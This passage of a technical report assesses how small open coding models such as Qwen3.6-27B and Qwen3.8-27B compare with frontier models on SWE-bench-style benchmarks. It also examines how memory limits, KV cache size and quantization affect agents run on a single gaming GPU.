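| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 42.7% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 16.7% |

Qwen3.8-27B scored 26 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B, close to its 29-point lead on DeepSWE 1.1. Alibaba couldn't have tuned the model to a benchmark that didn't exist yet. The original code changes were public, so some answers may still have leaked into the training data, but it's hard to see why that would help one Qwen model so much more than the other. Small models have made real progress beyond one familiar test.

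They are also much further behind the frontier here than their SWE-bench Verified scores indicate. Vals AI's table for that benchmark has Qwen3.8-27B ahead of GPT-5.5, but on Longtail-SWE it is 33 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out only a month before Qwen3.8-27B. Some of that gap is due to how Dobrovolskii and colleagues chose the tasks. To make the benchmark hard, they removed most of the tasks that Qwen3.8-27B solved in all three trial runs. This lowered its score more directly than any other model's, so the true gap is probably smaller.

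### Private and public benchmarks

In a 2026 comparison on 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions aren't freely available. The difference gives a rough idea of how much public tests favor open models.

The method is similar to the one behind the lags in this report. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of target scores, usually five points apart, and measured the time from when the first closed model reached each target to when the first open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several targets in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 reached them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The analysts left out targets where an untested model would probably have changed the result, which left about 110 measurements.

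Leaked questions and tuning could both explain the longer lag on private benchmarks, but so could other differences:

- The private benchmarks cover different skills. All three of the tests classed as reasoning were private, and open models were especially far behind on them.
- Evaluators often avoid sending private questions to Chinese developers, so they run the models through other companies' servers. Those servers sometimes run a model badly, which lowers its score.
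- Many of the scores on public benchmarks come from the developers themselves.

The comparison is only indirect evidence about models that run on a consumer GPU, because it covers open models of any size, many of which need a data center, and few of its benchmarks involve agentic coding. If small models benefit from public tests as much as the open models in the comparison, their measured lags on SWE-bench Verified would be about four months too short. They might benefit more, if Epoch AI is right about tuning, or less, if they memorize less of their training data.

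### Which way does the bias run?

Leaked answers change a lag only if they raise one model's score more than the other's. Qwen3.6-27B's lag is sensitive to such a difference. It matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 77.2% after 6.7 months. If leaks had inflated Qwen's score by five points more than Claude's, the closest frontier score would be Claude Sonnet 4's 72.7%, and the lag would be 11 months. If they had instead inflated Claude's score by five points more, Qwen3.5-27B would already have matched it in February 2026, after 4.9 months.

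The memorization studies give no reason to think that small models gained more from leaked answers, and the SWE-rebench result for Qwen3.5-27B is some evidence that they didn't. However, tuning probably favors small models, and faulty tests limit scores, which also makes it easier to catch up. Small models' large deficits on DeepSWE and Longtail-SWE are consistent with both effects, although neither comparison includes the 2025 frontier models needed to measure a lag.

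The lags are more likely too short than too long as a measure of general coding ability, but the evidence isn't good enough to correct individual dates. The bias is probably smallest for the matches of spring 2025, when scores were far below the limit and the training tasks came from other projects. It is probably largest for Qwen3.8-27B's match with Claude Opus 4.5, because a score of 86.0% is higher than a model should be able to reach without solving faulty tasks.

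## Do the scores survive on an actual gaming card?

The scores mostly seem to survive, although few people have checked. The best direct evidence comes from a modified version of Qwen3.6-27B, compressed to about 5 bits per weight, which solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified on one RTX 5090. That beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ties with o3. Claims that models match Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a gaming card still depend on scores from uncompressed models, plus indirect evidence that good 4-bit compression reduces an agent's performance only slightly.

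A coding agent needs memory for a long context as well as for the model's weights. A 32 GB card has room for both with Qwen3.6-27B, but fitting them on a 24 GB card usually requires further memory savings.

### The hardware behind the published scores

Alibaba's instructions for Qwen3.6-27B are written for a server. The commands in Unsloth's copy of the model card split the model across eight GPUs. Alibaba ran SWE-bench Verified with a 200,000-token context and advises users to allow at least 128,000 tokens. The notes under the scores don't give the precision of the weights. At their original 16 bits, the weights would take up 55.6 GB, far more than any gaming card holds.

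Mistral released Devstral Small 2 in an 8-bit format, so no 16-bit original exists. At 8 bits, its 24 billion parameters take up about 24 GB, which fills the memory of an RTX 4090 and leaves no room for the code the agent has to read.

The 90.0% run of Qwen3.6-27B used twelve RTX 4090 gaming cards, each modified to hold 48 GB of memory instead of 24, according to the developer's post on Alibaba Cloud's page for the model. Each copy of the model ran in 8 bits across four cards.

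Two small models, Inkling 2 Mini and gpt-oss-20b, avoid most of this problem. Both were trained with weights in a 4-bit format, which OpenAI used for most of gpt-oss-20b's weights during its later training, so neither needs a conversion that could reduce accuracy.

### How much memory a long session needs

A language model stores intermediate results called keys and values for every token in the context, so it doesn't have to recompute them for the next token. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the session.

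Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers, but only 16 of them use full attention, the kind that needs a growing cache. Each of the 16 stores one key and one value for each of 4 attention heads. Each key or value consists of 256 numbers of 2 bytes, so one token takes

16 × 4 × 256 × 2 × 2 = 65,536 bytes, or 64 KiB.

A context of 131,072 tokens therefore takes 8 GiB. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB, and a card sold as 24 GB holds 24 GiB.) The other 48 layers keep a fixed-size summary that takes less than 0.2 GiB. With full attention in all 64 layers, the cache would take 32 GiB.

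maci0's *Qwopus3.6 27B Coder NVFP4*, which describes a model of the same size and design, lists a 4-bit version of the weights at 18 GB, or 16.8 GiB. That is more than a quarter of 55.6 GB because 4-bit files also store scaling factors and usually keep some sensitive layers at higher precision. The weights and cache together take up 24.8 GiB, slightly too much for a 24 GB card even before counting the working memory for the computation.

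The same arithmetic gives very different results for other small models:

| Model | 4-bit weights | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.8 GiB | 24 KiB | 3 GiB | 15.8 GiB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.8 GiB | 64 KiB | 8 GiB | 24.8 GiB |
| Devstral Small 1.1 | 14.5 GiB, with working memory | 160 KiB | 20 GiB | 34.5 GiB |

Devstral has fewer parameters than Qwen3.6-27B but needs much more memory in a long session, because all 40 of its layers use full attention, with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. Abkin, Flesher and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Energy Cost of Quantized Agents on Shared GPUs*, ran it with 4-bit weights on an 80 GB data-center card, set aside 72 GiB for the model, and measured room for 377,120 tokens of context. At 160 KiB each, these tokens take 57.5 GiB, leaving the 14.5 GiB in the table for everything else.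 A 24 GB card would then have room for about 62,000 tokens and a 32 GB card for about 115,000.

OpenAI advertised gpt-oss-20b as needing only 16 GB of memory. The weights fit, but a full context would leave about 0.2 GiB for the computation and the display. Mavrin concludes that 16 GB is not enough for agents, which also need to keep the cache from one step to the next. The model fits easily on a 24 GB card.

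### Fitting Qwen3.6-27B on a 24 GB card

The simplest way to save memory is to store the cache in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the cache to 4 GiB and reduces the total for Qwen3.6-27B to 20.8 GiB. One of Unsloth's 4-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B runs in 24 GB and includes calibration for an 8-bit cache, which Unsloth says doubles the possible context length.

The effect of an 8-bit cache on coding is hard to judge from the one small test available. In a test on the developer's blog Desigeek (2026), Qwen3.6-27B attempted 34 Python exercises from Aider Polyglot. With the normal cache, it solved 76.5% within two tries. With an 8-bit cache it solved 73.5%, or 85.3% when the software first measured the typical size of the stored numbers and scaled its rounding to match. But an earlier test of what appears to be the same normal setup also scored 85.3%. The scores differ by at most four exercises,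 so the differences could all be noise.

A smaller 4-bit file also works, since "4-bit" covers a range of sizes. At 4.16 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B would take up about 14 GB and leave room for a full 16-bit cache.

Another approach is to keep only part of the history on the card. Coding agents commonly shorten a long history by summarizing it, which can lose details. *KVMem* (2026) describes a system that keeps the whole history and selects part of it for each step. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 48.4% of DeepSWE attempts with this method and 43.8% with summaries. These percentages would fit 16 tasks with four attempts each. The difference would then be three successes in 64 attempts, so the gain is uncertain.

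### What compression does to long tasks

A clean test of compression runs the same model in the same scaffold and changes only the number of bits. *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) comes closest to this for long coding tasks. Kim compressed Qwen3.8-27B with a new method and also collected results that Unsloth published for older methods. Unsloth makes compressed versions of open models, so both sets of results come from people testing their own products.

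| Tester | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved, of 113 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth | 16 | 45.7 | 59.2% |
| Unsloth | 4.16 | 41.0 | 55.7% |
| Unsloth | 3.80 | 42.5 | 56.7% |
| Unsloth | 3.00 (another group's file) | 29.0 | 51.2% |
| Unsloth | 2.50 | 24.5 | 44.6% |
| Kim | 16 | 44 | 62.6% |
| Kim | 3.00 | 47 | 63.8% |
| Kim | 2.50 | 46 | 60.2% |
| Kim | 2.00 | 33 | 52.4% |

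In Unsloth's tests, the versions near 4 bits solved 7% to 10% fewer DeepSWE tasks than the original. The 3.80-bit version did slightly better than the 4.16-bit one, so the noise is probably as large as the differences between them. Kim also cites two tests of Nvidia's own 4-bit version, which came within 1.6 points of the original on Terminal-Bench and solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks. A 4-bit version seems likely to solve between 0% and 10% fewer tasks than the original.

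Short tests can miss the performance a model loses to quantization. In Unsloth's results, the 3-bit version scored 96.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original, but it solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. A DeepSWE task takes an agent about 150 tool calls on average, so small errors have many more chances to affect the result.

Kim's method does much better at 3 bits, apparently because of which errors it prioritizes. Many methods adjust the compressed weights using samples of web text, but Kim used records of the original model working as an agent and measured how far the compressed model's predictions differed from the original's. The measurement counted only the words the model had written, not the files and tool output it had read. The method also gives more bits to the parts of the network where rounding does the most harm.

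At 3 bits, the text-only model takes 10.1 GB, so even a 24 GB card would have room for a context of about 200,000 tokens. Kim's result needs confirmation because it comes from one attempt per task, and the statistical error is large enough to hide a loss of about four points on DeepSWE's partial-credit score. The sample sessions were also software tasks similar to the test, although Kim removed every project that appears in DeepSWE. Tuning of this kind can hurt other skills. An early 2-bit version tuned only on coding sessions scored 77.3% on AIME, and adding general material raised that to 86.0%.

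Unsloth warns against using its 1-bit versions, the most compressed, as agents because they loop, return empty answers and fail to call tools properly.

### Same score, more mistakes

A compressed agent can keep its score while making more mistakes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compares a 16-bit agent with its 4-bit version on 456 customer service conversations. The scores were about the same, but the share of tool calls that named a nonexistent tool rose from 19.5% to 38.3% in the 4-bit version. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the agent usually recovered before reaching that limit. In a scaffold that allows fewer failures, the same mistakes could end the run.

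Small coding models show a similar pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports no statistically significant loss on competition programming problems when Devstral Small 1.1 and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder were compressed to 4 bits. But some of the models worked differently after compression. The smallest, which had often solved problems on the first try, relied much more on running its code and trying again.

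These extra steps cost time and electricity. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, compared 4-bit and 8-bit versions of two small models, one of them Devstral Small 2. The 4-bit versions used 6% to 16% less energy per token on average. In one database task, however, a 4-bit model wrote 59% more tokens to get the same result. The saving per token was 14%, and tools and waiting changed the total by a factor of 0.94, so the energy per completed task was

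0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 ≈ 1.29

times that of the 8-bit version. In the worst case, the 4-bit model used 3.5 times as much energy. The extra tokens came from badly formed tool calls, repeats of tests that had already passed, and failed attempts.

In the closest published comparison on SWE-bench Verified, Abkin, Flesher and colleagues used only eight of its tasks, along with eight data-analysis tasks. When four agents shared a data-center GPU, the 4-bit models needed 49% more energy per completed task than the 8-bit ones, partly because they completed fewer tasks. Eight SWE-bench tasks are too few to estimate how many points 4-bit Devstral would lose on all 500.

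Compression can also fail completely. One of the two 4-bit versions of Qwen3.6-27B that Desigeek tried loaded normally but answered every prompt with only punctuation. The other scored higher than the 16-bit original, but noise explains that better than any benefit from rounding, since the test had only 34 exercises.

### SWE-bench Verified on one RTX 5090

The most direct evidence comes from Qwopus, a family of hobbyist models made by training Qwen models further. Two versions based on Qwen3.6-27B, both compressed to about 5 bits, ran SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single RTX 5090.

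Jackrong (2026) reports in *Qwopus-3.6-27B-Coder* that the coding version solved 335 of the 500 tasks (67.0%) with written reasoning switched off. That is 4.7 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.1 points below o3.

In *Qwopus3.6-27B v2 (dense)*, kylehessling1 reports that the earlier Qwopus v2, with reasoning on, solved 152 of 202 tasks, or 75.2%. The card held a 160,000-token context in 16 bits and used about 31 GB in total, of which 10 GiB was cache by the arithmetic above. Jackrong quotes this result as the model's SWE-bench Verified score without mentioning that it covers only two-fifths of the benchmark. Even if the 202 tasks are a fair sample, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 81%.

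Neither run isolates the effect of compression, because Qwopus isn't the model Alibaba tested. Qwopus's training data included reconstructed reasoning from Claude Opus models and about 10,000 tool-use sessions from two large open models. This training could have raised its score, hiding a loss from compression, or lowered it, making compression look more harmful than it is. The coding version scored 10.2 points below Alibaba's figure for the original model, but it also ran without reasoning and probably in a different scaffold. Running the original Qwen3.6-27B at 16, 5 and 4 bits in the same scaffold would show how much compression alone changes the score.

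Sampling settings may affect scores as much as the number of bits per weight. An earlier Qwopus model based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B returned 78 empty patches at a temperature of 0.1, while v2 returned one at a temperature of 1.0. The models differ too, but kylehessling1 blames low temperature for making them repeat the same reasoning until they run out of steps. *Qwopus3.6-35B-A3B-Coder — NVFP4* (2026) reports 62.4% on 300 "submitted-patch" cases for a coding version of the mixture-of-experts model, also at about 5 bits. If those cases exclude tasks on which the model submitted nothing, its score across all tasks is lower.

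### How long does a task take?

Qwopus v2 took 19 hours and 29 minutes to attempt its 202 tasks, with a median of 67 steps per task. At that rate, just under six minutes per task, the full benchmark would take two days, and the ten trials that Anthropic ran for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would take 20 days. These run times help explain why so few people have tested small models at home.

In kylehessling1's other tests, the card generated about 44 tokens per second. The coding version reached about 100 by drafting several tokens ahead and then checking them together. Mixture-of-experts models can be even faster, including on older hardware. InsiderLLM's *Qwen's Coding Model Looked Like the Worst* reports that a 4-bit Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B generated 190 tokens per second on an RTX 3090 after a 4,000-token prompt, and 118 after a 32,000-token one.

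The same RTX 3090 ran the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-Next at 46 to 48 tokens per second, with part of the model in system memory. That is about as fast as the dense 27-billion-parameter model on the much newer RTX 5090, so the larger models this report excludes can be practical on a well-equipped gaming PC.

An agent also has to process its history. With default settings, the RTX 3090 running the smaller Qwen coder took about 13 seconds to process a 32,000-token prompt. Repeating that at each of 67 steps would add almost 15 minutes to a task, so the cache has to stay in memory between steps.

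The biggest drawback of using a single card is the time that long reasoning takes. At 44 tokens per second, one RTX 5090 would need six weeks to generate the 160 million tokens that Qwen3.8-27B used on Artificial Analysis's index at its highest reasoning effort, or almost three weeks for the 75 million it used at medium effort. A data center can spread that work over many GPUs, but someone at home has to wait or accept the lower scores that come with less reasoning.

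### Which matches have people shown on one card?

| Frontier score | Best evidence from one unmodified gaming card |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33.2% to 49.0% | Shown by Qwopus Coder, 67.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 62.3% | Shown by Qwopus Coder, 67.0% |
| o3, 69.1% | Tied by Qwopus Coder, 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 72.7%, and GPT-5, 74.9% | Suggested by Qwopus v2, 75.2% of 202 tasks |
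| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.2% | Inferred from Alibaba's score for Qwen3.6-27B |

The Qwopus runs show what a gaming card could do in 2026, but they don't confirm the dates of the 2025 matches, which other models achieved. Of those models, gpt-oss-20b requires the least extrapolation to a gaming card. Mavrin got 60.4% with the released model on one GPU and a 131,072-token context. The paper doesn't name the GPU, but the same setup should fit on any 24 GB card.

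Compression could change the date for matching the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet only slightly. Devstral Small 1.1 led that model by 4.6 points and might lose the lead at 4 bits or with a shorter context, but gpt-oss-20b would then be the first to match it, less than a month later. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, any loss would erase KAT-Dev-32B's lead of half a task, and the date could move from September to December 2025, when Devstral Small 2 came out.

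The match with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is just as fragile, because Qwen3.6-27B equaled its score exactly. If 4-bit compression made Qwen3.6-27B fail 5% of the tasks it now solves, its score would fall to 73.3%, still above Claude Sonnet 4 but below GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first model to match Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a gaming card might then be Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026 or Inkling 2 Mini in November. A November match would come almost 14 months after Claude Sonnet 4.5's release, compared with under seven for Qwen3.6-27B.
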